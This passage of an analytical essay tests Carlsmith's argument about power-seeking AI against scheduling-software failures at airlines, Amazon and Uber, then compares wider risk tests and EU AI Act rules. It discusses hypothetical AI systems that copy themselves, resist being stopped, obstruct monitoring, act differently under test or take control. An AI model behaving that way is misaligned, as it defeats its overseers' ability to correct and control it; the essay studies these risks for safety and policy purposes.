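The argument is that a system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and won't try to keep that power when people decide to stop it. People should therefore be able to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reaches an existential scale.

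People can also learn from limited accidents. Planes and rockets became safer partly because engineers could study crashes and try again. Carlsmith thinks power-seeking systems would allow much less trial and error, because they could copy themselves and become harder to stop as they gained power. In this respect they are more like an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

The virus also exposes a gap in the argument, because it has no plans or goals but can do far more harm than its initial position would suggest by replicating. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to power-seeking systems than nuclear waste is, though they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. The most important factor may be whether a harm can keep growing despite people's efforts to stop it, and power-seeking is one way for that to happen.

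Scheduling software doesn't replicate. The closest thing in the record is the feedback loop in delivery deadlines, where riders' shortcuts lead to shorter deadlines and then to more shortcuts. But the speed of a scooter limits this loop, and the platform can relax the deadline at any time.

### Noticing, containing and correcting

| Case | When people noticed | How long the disruption or dispute lasted | Correction |
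|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest's crew software | Within days | About ten days | Software fix within weeks |
| IndiGo's rosters | At once | About a week | Regulator ordered changes; IndiGo wants looser duty limits |
| Louisville's bus routes | First day | More than a week of missed classes | Incomplete; most buses still made three runs in January 2024 |
| Amazon's pace of work | By 2020, inside the company | Years | Partial; Amazon disputes that pace causes injuries |
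| Uber drivers' pay | After the 2023 pricing change | Years | Some disclosure; Uber disputes the figures |
| Uber's automated suspensions | By 2020 | Years | Fine in 2026, which Uber has appealed |

In every case, the organization using the software could stop or overrule it, so the step about resistance holds. The step about existing power also holds, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the people who deploy a system can give it a great deal of power even if it never seeks any. IndiGo's rosters could disrupt travel across India because the airline dominates the domestic market, and Amazon's tracking software affects hundreds of thousands of people because Amazon employs them.

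People noticed the transport failures quickly because canceled flights and missing buses are hard to overlook. Warehouse injuries and low pay also have other causes, so it takes careful statistics to tell how much the software contributed. Amazon's internal teams had millions of data points and still reached opposite conclusions about speed and injuries. Some of the delay in correcting slow harms therefore comes from real uncertainty about their causes.

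But uncertainty is only part of the explanation, because companies can end a slow harm quickly when they want to. Gap stopped on-call shifts immediately by changing its scheduling program, without waiting for a study of their effects. Amazon paused its write-ups for slow work early in the pandemic and later resumed them.

Carlsmith argues only that people would correct such harms before they became existential, so the long disputes don't refute him. A harm can last for years without growing. Amazon's injury rate, for instance, stayed high but didn't climb. The disputes do show that people don't all share an interest in correcting the problem.

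### When the owner defends the system

A company that profits from a harmful system may fight to keep it. Amazon appealed Washington State's citations, Uber is appealing its Dutch fine, and IndiGo's managing director has asked for a review of the duty limits. Companies can do this without the software doing anything, and it may make little difference to a worker waiting for a lower quota whether the program or its owner prevents the change.

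Carlsmith lists lobbying, regulatory capture and the obstruction of monitoring among the ways a misaligned AI system might gain influence. But a company can lobby on behalf of software that can't represent its own off switch, so a system could get some of the protection that power-seeking would bring without seeking power.

In the earlier work-rate example, cutting the rate from 250 to 100 would spare workers 2,625 in harm but cost the company 1,500 in output. If the company bears none of the harm, it should be willing to spend up to 1,500 on lawyers and lobbyists to prevent the change. The workers have more at stake in total, but they may be too numerous and poorly organized to spend as much.

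Climate change strengthens the objection. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith's report came out in 2021. Carlsmith uses this history to argue that early warnings about power-seeking AI may not be enough. But carbon dioxide doesn't seek power, so the history also shows that people can notice a passive harm and fail to correct it for decades. We can't assume that they will correct the passive harms of AI.

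The best reply is that this problem comes from institutions, not from the planner's cognition. Amazon would have the same reason to defend its targets without the software. If it kept the software but had to pay for all the harm, much of that reason would disappear. In the work-rate example, a company that bears a share s of the harm does best at a rate of 100 divided by s, up to the cap of 250.

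| Share of harm the company bears | Rate it chooses |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | 250 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 80% | 125 |
| 100% | 100 |

The solver is equally capable in every row, and only the company's incentives change. Examining how the solver plans wouldn't reveal which rate the company will choose.

Carlsmith counts corporations as human in his argument, though he says this doesn't make them harmless. They remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways a fully automated company would not be. The cases partly support this. Amazon's own staff proposed limits on the pace of work, Senate investigators obtained hundreds of its documents, and regulators could locate and fine Uber. An AI system that had copied itself onto unknown computers would be much harder to hold to account.

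Some companies that appear to be protecting a harmful system by appealing or seeking looser limits may also legitimately disagree about whether the system is harmful, or about whether the remedy is worth its drawbacks. A judge ruled for Amazon in Washington State after months of hearings, and the limits that IndiGo wants to loosen do have drawbacks.

The reply successfully defends the test, because a criterion for finding AI systems that would resist people can't be expected to find companies that would. But the reply also means that the limited-harm argument must assume that the people who suffer the harm can eventually overrule the people who profit from it. This assumption has often failed for years when the harm was modest and fell on workers.

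Owners have more reason to stop a harm that threatens everyone, because they and their families would be in danger too. Even then, they might not stop it if each company contributed only a small part of the total, as with carbon emissions. Carlsmith raises the same worry about developers who each take a small risk with a power-seeking system. This institutional problem therefore applies to AI systems whether or not they seek power, but power-seeking systems would also resist being stopped.

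### From an airline collapse to a trillion dollars

The Southwest collapse cost the airline about $800 million before tax, according to FlightGlobal. About 1,250 collapses of that size would reach the $1 trillion threshold in premise 4 of Carlsmith's argument.

The airline's costs for that quarter leave out some of the damage. Southwest expected to lose another $300 million to $350 million early in 2023, mostly because people booked fewer flights, according to Travel Market Report's *Southwest Airlines Says Fallout from December Meltdown Will Continue into 2023*. If each of the two million stranded passengers also lost $1,000 that the airline never repaid (an invented figure, and probably too high), the total would be a little over $3 billion, and the threshold would still be more than 300 times larger.

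Carlsmith gives several other disasters for comparison.

| Event | Estimated cost | Share of the $1 trillion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, direct costs | $20 billion | 2% |
| Hurricane Katrina | $160 billion | 16% |
| Chernobyl | $770 billion | 77% |
| Covid-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 1,600% |

Comparing the threshold with a single collapse is somewhat unfair, because premise 4 adds up the damage from many systems. Slow harms could also add up to much more than the famous failures. If software cost each of the EU's 43 million platform workers €500 a year (again an invented figure), they would lose €21.5 billion a year, more than the cost of 20 Southwest collapses. At that rate, their losses would take over 45 years to reach a trillion euros. Much of that money would go to customers and shareholders, so it would be a transfer from workers rather than a loss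 to society as a whole.

Premise 4 is alarming because a system could use the money, computers or influence it had gained to make its next attempt harder to stop, not because of the size of the damage. Covid-19 cost the United States 16 times the threshold without permanently disempowering anyone. Even for power-seeking systems, Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that damage on this scale would lead to the disempowerment of nearly all humanity, assuming the earlier premises hold. A trillion dollars of canceled flights and lost wages would be terrible, but it wouldn't give a crew solver any new ability to cause further damage.

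### What safe schedulers can tell us about capable planners

Airlines have used optimizers for decades, and none of these systems is known to have tried to gain power. This is very weak evidence that planning in general is safe.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that capable, strategically aware planners would seek power by default. A crew solver can choose only among sets of crew trips, so the probability that it produces one is 1 whether or not such planners would seek power. By Bayes' rule, the updated chance is (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1), which is still 40%, no matter how many schedules the solver produces.

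Carlsmith's 2025 essay helps explain what better evidence would look like. It describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to go on the run. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job and how much she wants the money, objects to lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. If she decides against it, we learn something about her motives. But we learn nothing about the motives of a colleague who has never heard of the payment system, and a crew solver is in that colleague's position.

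Whether a system seeks power depends on its circumstances as well as its motives. As Carlsmith points out, most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Similarly, a system that doesn't seek power when it is hard to get might do so once its abilities made it easy. A system that cares only about finishing a task in the next ten minutes also has little use for extra computers that would take an hour to acquire. Tests of capable systems therefore need to vary what the system could gain, how easily it could succeed and how far ahead it plans. As Ofria's organisms showed, a system may also behave differently under test.

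However, weak evidence of safety isn't evidence of danger. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the case for expecting dangerous power-seeking also has a gap. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not pursue it, or may not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about things like fairness and other people's welfare.

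One of the models that Thorstad criticizes divides the universe into regions. An agent moves resources between regions to maximize the total value it assigns to them, and it will drain any region it doesn't value. A crew-scheduling solver does something similar on a tiny scale when it removes slack that its objective doesn't reward. But the solver can drain only the resources the airline has included in its scheduling problem, while a catastrophe would require an agent to take resources that people were actively defending. Scheduling failures are evidence that optimizers neglect what their objectives leave out, but not that they will fight for more resources.

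Thorstad also asks whether a simple technical fix would eliminate a proposed threat. The vendor used such a fix to close the gap in Southwest's software within weeks. Amazon's work targets have lasted much longer, although lowering them would be technically trivial. Technical difficulty therefore seems to explain little about which harms in the record have lasted.

Carlsmith has partly accepted this criticism, admitting in the 2025 essay that earlier work left the link between goals and power-seeking "too amorphous". If the stricter conditions in that essay make catastrophic power-seeking less likely than Carlsmith thought in 2021, the overall risk is lower, but that doesn't make schedulers any more dangerous.

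The record is more informative about planning without strategic awareness. Crew solvers do useful work on very large problems without modeling the effects of gaining power, which supports the idea that some valuable planning doesn't need the most dangerous combination of abilities. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build strategically aware planners even if they became affordable, partly because narrow systems might handle most tasks. Narrow systems already do much of the work in crew scheduling.

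But the same cases show why companies might want a broader system. At Southwest, people had to deal by hand with whatever the solver's model left out, such as jammed phone lines and missing hotel rooms. A system that understood how the whole airline worked, including its managers and its control center, might have coped much better. Carlsmith links strategic awareness to this ability to understand what is going on and deal with other people. An airline could fix some kinds of brittleness with better data or more slack. If it instead chose a planner with a much broader model of the world, it might bring the software closer to the kind of system Carlsmith worries about.

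## Wider tests for dangerous AI, applied to the same cases

None of the systems in the record meets Carlsmith's test, because none has strategic awareness. Several researchers and one major law use wider tests, which produce very different results for a crew solver like SkySolver, a warehouse quota system like Amazon's, and a ride-hailing platform like Uber that sets its drivers' pay.

### Agency as a matter of degree

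*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. Four characteristics increase it, especially in combination. *Underspecification* is how far the system can reach a goal without being told how. *Directness of impact* is how far it affects the world with no human in between. *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if it were built to achieve a measurable objective. *Long-term planning* is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another or looks well ahead.

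The ratings below are a rough application of the four characteristics to the three systems.

| | Crew solver | Warehouse quota system | Platform that sets pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High: nobody tells it which trips to choose | Low: it counts, ranks and flags by fixed rules | Probably high, but Uber doesn't disclose its method |
| Directness of impact | Low if staff check the roster | Medium: it can start discipline, but managers excuse some pauses | High: offers go straight to drivers |
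| Goal-directedness | High | Low | Probably high |
| Long-term planning | Medium: a month of linked trips | Low | Unclear |

The quota system is the least agentic of the three, yet it is the one with a plausible link to physical injury. So a system's agency is a poor guide to how much harm it does today. Chan and colleagues accept that many diffuse, delayed harms come from algorithms that don't plan far ahead, but their main concern is with future systems. They also argue against the belief that developers fully control what their systems do, while insisting that people remain responsible for the results.

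Chan and colleagues suggest that society could set a threshold of agency and keep any system above it out of sectors such as finance, health care and energy. Such a threshold would be hard to set because it requires a rule for combining the four characteristics, and different rules can rank the same systems differently. Suppose a crew solver scores 9, 1, 9 and 9 out of ten, and a pay platform scores 6, 9, 6 and 5. The solver has the higher average, 7 to 6.5. But if the characteristics matter mostly in combination, it may make more sense to multiply the scores, and then the platform ranks higher, with 1,620 to the solver's 729.

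### Effects that nobody could stop

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define *prepotent* AI by its effects. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change.

The definition of prepotent technology deliberately doesn't assume that the system is a rational agent. A technology might become prepotent without planning anything, by copying itself too quickly for people to respond, as a virus does in a body. It might also outperform the world's scientists and engineers, or persuade nations to give up control of their resources. The definition therefore covers the runaway, unplanned harms that Carlsmith's argument mostly leaves to a footnote.

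None of the three systems comes close to meeting either condition. The paper's closest example to a scheduler is one that Critch and Krueger quote from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, because the warehouse fills with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Like several systems in the record, the factory has a bad objective and slow feedback, but anyone who noticed the problem could have switched it off.

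Under the condition about stopping, a technology counts as unstoppable only if people couldn't stop it *even if they all agreed to*. Amazon could lower its work targets at any time, so its defense of them doesn't make them unstoppable. Burning coal would also count as stoppable, although people have failed to stop it for decades. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this gap and describe a category of AI that leads to extinction even though humanity could have prevented it at every stage, but they don't pursue it. This is the most important category if the danger comes from owners and institutions.

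### When people supply the strategy

Another way to widen Carlsmith's test is to include systems that rely on people for planning. A government could own a system extraordinarily good at hacking and persuasion but with no goals of its own, and officials could decide whom to target, when to act and how to avoid detection. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, worked roughly like this, with a strategy that came entirely from the people who built it. On this view, an existential catastrophe becomes possible once a system is capable enough, perhaps years before any system has strategic awareness.

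A crew solver is not dangerous by this standard, because producing cheaper rosters doesn't help anyone seize a country. The quota system and the pay platform come a little closer, because they let a few managers direct hundreds of thousands of workers more closely than supervisors could. But that power is limited to the company's business.

This test may differ less from Carlsmith's than it appears, because Carlsmith allows people to perform some of a planner's steps. Officials and their hacking system could therefore count together as one strategically aware planner. The practical difference is larger, because police, courts and limits on access can restrain people who misuse a system but would do little about a system that developed dangerous aims itself.

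### The organization as the source of danger

System safety is a branch of engineering that grew out of work on missiles and aircraft. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out its best-known modern version in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson argues that accidents happen when an organization fails to keep a process within safe limits, which can occur even if every component works as designed. To stay within those limits, whoever controls the process needs an accurate picture of it, the means to change it, and feedback on the results. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applied these ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arguing that engineers can't make an AI system safe by looking only at the model.

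This approach explains the Southwest collapse better than any other test here. SkySolver did what GE had built it to do. The danger came from a control loop in which the airline's information about its crews fell behind events and staff had no fast way to update it. Amazon's warehouse managers could slow the work and had some feedback on injuries, but no limit on injuries overrode the output targets. Uber's suspended drivers lacked a feedback channel, since they struggled to reach anyone who could correct a mistake.

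All three systems are therefore hazardous in the wrong organization, but so is almost any other software, including Comair's counter and Southwest's refund website. That makes system safety a good method for investigating a particular workplace but a poor way to pick out dangerous AI. It also works best when everyone agrees on what counts as an accident. Nobody wants a plane stranded without a crew, but Uber and its drivers can disagree about whether lower pay per hour is a failure.

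### Classing systems by their use

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI according to what people use it for. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or serves a listed purpose, such as managing workers. SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide* reproduces the wording for that purpose, which covers systems that decide the terms of work, monitor and evaluate performance, or "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". The category exists because such decisions affect people's rights to work, to fair conditions and to equal treatment.

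In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Their examples of high-risk systems include tools that set pay, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The label brings duties to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, but it doesn't ban the system.

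These duties don't apply yet. In mid-2026, the EU postponed the rules for AI that manages workers from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products follow on August 2, 2028. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

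How the Act treats a crew solver depends first on whether the solver is AI at all. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but exclude systems that improve or speed up traditional optimization. They add that many years of established use suggest a system does only "basic data processing", and airlines have used crew optimizers for decades. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that this exclusion contradicts the Act, and Conventus Law's *EU* calls it odd because many AI tools simply solve optimization problems.

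Even if a crew solver counts as AI, it probably isn't high-risk when it builds trips for unnamed crews. The later step, which assigns those trips to particular people, could be high-risk if it used information such as a pilot's record of lateness.

The quota system monitors workers' performance, which is plainly on the list, but it counts scans and flags the slowest 5% using fixed rules that people wrote. The 2025 guidelines exclude such software from the definition of AI. If Amazon replaced the rules with a learned model that predicted who would fall behind, the Act would be much more likely to apply, though a worker might get the same warning either way.

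A platform that uses machine learning to set each driver's pay is the clearest of the three cases, and it would probably be high-risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* reports that exceptions exempt some listed systems from the label, but not those that profile people. The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, covers automated decisions about platform workers whether or not the software counts as AI.

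### Damage that builds up

The tests so far apply to one system or one organization at a time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) looks at the combined effect of many. It distinguishes a *decisive* AI catastrophe, a sudden event such as a superintelligent system taking control, from an *accumulative* one, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens a society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

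Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have already worn down trust and institutions. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents, markets crash, and governments are too weak and divided to respond together. No AI system in the story could have caused the collapse alone.

On this view, all three systems could contribute to a catastrophe. Crew solvers remove slack from transport, quota systems extend surveillance, and pay platforms can make incomes less secure. But it's hard to say how much any of them would contribute. Kasirzadeh says not every social harm has existential implications, and leaves open how to decide when the accumulated damage becomes critical.

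The argument depends on whether AI failures reduce a society's capacity for repair, which can't be determined by counting the failures. A simple model shows why. Suppose one failure a month adds 1 unit of damage, and repairs remove 20% of the accumulated damage each month. The damage levels off at 5 units, where repairs remove as much as each new failure adds. If collapse begins at 10 units, this society is safe indefinitely. Now suppose the failures also weaken the courts, regulators and engineers who make the repairs, and the repair rate drops to 5%. The damage then rises toward 20 units and passes 10 in about eight months, although failures are no more frequent than before.

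### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that needs no trigger. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't function without human work and thought. Companies need employees, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and all of these people can refuse.

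If AI does most of this work more cheaply, that protection weakens. Firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that don't. The problem then spreads from the economy to politics, because companies can use their wealth to influence governments. People could permanently lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none sought power.

The paper cites logistics algorithms as one place where people have already delegated a small share of economic decisions. But delegation in the three systems is quite limited. A crew solver replaces some of the work of planners, and the airline still needs pilots. A quota system pushes people to work faster, which is useful only while people do the work. Uber's software does the job of dispatchers and some managers but can't carry a passenger without a driver. Under this theory, driverless cars would be a much bigger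 step than dynamic pricing, because Uber would no longer need drivers.

The record also suggests that being needed gives workers less protection than the theory implies. Uber needs drivers but can replace any one of them. Southwest's pilots are much harder to replace, but years of warnings from their union didn't get the airline to fix its scheduling systems.

### Early stages or ordinary failures?

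Scheduling failures look like early stages of both stories because they are small and spread across many industries, and nobody intended most of the damage. But we would expect them even if neither story were true, because complicated organizations have always had failures that they later repaired.

The accumulative view would have better evidence if failures in one area had made failures elsewhere worse. The record contains many cascades within an airline or a bus network, but nothing suggests that the Southwest collapse affected warehouse injuries or drivers' pay. The closest thing to a wider danger is that several airlines used SkySolver. A single storm could in principle have pushed all of them past the same limit, but only Southwest reached it.

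Another test is whether repairs are becoming slower, and the record is mixed. GE fixed SkySolver quickly, but Southwest hadn't dealt with the cause of its 2021 breakdown. The EU has delayed its rules on worker management by 16 months. This may partly reflect the corporate influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect, though missing standards are a more mundane explanation.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both theories for modeling only feedback that makes the danger worse. Jedlička argues that they describe a society moving toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real technologies provoke conflict that can redirect them. The optimizer cases support this. Italian unions took Deliveroo to court, British drivers pooled their data, and pilots publicly embarrassed their airline's managers.

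The criticism is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check. They claim that opposition will weaken as people become less necessary. The cases show that opposition works slowly now, but they can't test this claim because every company in them still depended on human workers.

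### False alarms and misses

Widening a test has a drawback, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. Suppose a country has 10,000 programs that schedule, time or pay workers, and 100 of them do serious harm. Regulators can choose among three tests to decide which programs to review.

| Programs that regulators review | Number reviewed | Harmful programs found | Harmful programs missed | Harmless programs reviewed |
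|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with strategic awareness | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Those that make decisions about individual workers | 2,000 | 70 | 30 | 1,930 |
| Nearly all that plan or measure work | 8,000 | 95 | 5 | 7,905 |

If each review costs €20,000, the middle test costs about €570,000 for each harmful program it finds. The widest test finds 25 more, at €4.8 million for each additional program. If a typical harmful program costs society €2 million and a review prevents that harm, the middle test is worth its cost, but widening it further is not.

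If the purpose is instead to prevent an existential catastrophe, missing one dangerous system could do more harm than any number of needless reviews. But adding 8,000 schedulers to the list wouldn't reduce the chance of a miss, because the systems that might seize power aren't among them. It would mostly use up the time of the people who should be looking for those systems.

Reviewing each program separately, however strictly, would not reveal a gradual loss of human control. All 10,000 programs could pass while people steadily lost the ability to run airlines, warehouses and shops without them. Detecting that loss would require measuring how much people depend on all the programs together.

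The EU is already having this argument. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time. By contrast, Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the same amendments took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Their hypothetical example is a warehouse forklift whose automatic braking system fails to recognize a person stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record of why. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent protections to the separate law on machinery.

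The forklift's braking system has no strategy and barely any plan, so a test based on agency would miss it. But ordinary product safety law can deal with it if it requires suitable tests and records. Leaving a system out of one test is dangerous mainly when no other rule covers it.

### A separate test for each harm

Kasirzadeh proposes different oversight for the two types of existential risk. For decisive risks, governments would monitor advanced AI development centrally, much as they try to control nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, a network of bodies would each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do when looking for threats to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh also thinks social and existential risks shouldn't be treated as unrelated, so the two kinds of oversight would have to work together.

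The same idea extends to the more ordinary harms in the record. One possible division follows.

| Harm | What to check | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden collapse of a service | Whether staff can recover if the planner fails or the number of changes triples | Transport regulators and school districts |
| Slow harm to workers | Injuries at different work rates, pay including waiting time, success of appeals | Labor and data protection authorities |
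| AI that resists control | What the system could gain, how far ahead it plans, how it behaves when power is within reach | Specialists with access to advanced models |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Share of major decisions that AI makes, and whether people could still take them back | Statistics agencies |

The last row draws on measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount those systems spend without supervision. For schedulers, it would also be useful to measure how many days an airline could operate with manual scheduling.

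Using separate tests seems better than stretching one definition of dangerous AI to cover every case. A transport regulator could have tested Southwest's recovery plans without deciding whether SkySolver was an agent, and an inspector can measure injuries in a warehouse whose software is too simple to count as AI. The AI Act already takes a small step in this direction by regulating AI systems according to the risks of their use and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

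Separate tests could still leave gaps. A labor authority might assume that the AI specialists were watching for a loss of human control, while the specialists assumed that a scheduling program was a labor matter. The division could also become an excuse to neglect whichever harm had the weakest regulator, which, judging by these cases, would probably be the slow harm to workers. Sharing data would help, but someone would also need the authority to act when several small warnings suggested the same problem.

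### Planners joined to agents

These tests are harder to keep separate when a company connects a narrow planner to a more general AI system. Suppose an airline asks a language-model agent to limit cancellations during a storm. The agent reads weather reports, changes the solver's penalties, runs it, messages the crews, books hotels and runs it again. The solver is still the same program, but the agent might have the strategic awareness that the solver lacks, and it can use the solver for the part of the planning that language models do badly.

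Parts of this combination have existed for some time. Chan and colleagues note that Amazon had applied reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to its supply chain by 2019. In 2023, Microsoft researchers described OptiGuide, which uses a language model to turn a planner's plain-language questions into changes to a supply chain solver's inputs. The HeuriGym benchmark tests whether language models can write the planning program themselves. None of these examples involves an agent running an airline through a storm, and a benchmark isn't evidence that companies have given agents that authority.

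They do have reasons to try, since such an agent could take over the calls and hotel bookings that overwhelmed Southwest's schedulers. The combined system would score higher than the solver on at least two of the four characteristics that increase agency, because it would need fewer instructions and could act without waiting for staff.

The EU's draft guidelines deal with part of this problem. If several AI systems work together to influence a decision about a person, regulators assess the combination, according to Mondaq. The same rule would make sense for a test of power-seeking. An airline that connected its old solver to an agent would then need a new assessment, even if the solver's code hadn't changed. The assessment would have to cover what the agent could spend, whom it could instruct, and whether staff could still run the airline after disconnecting it.
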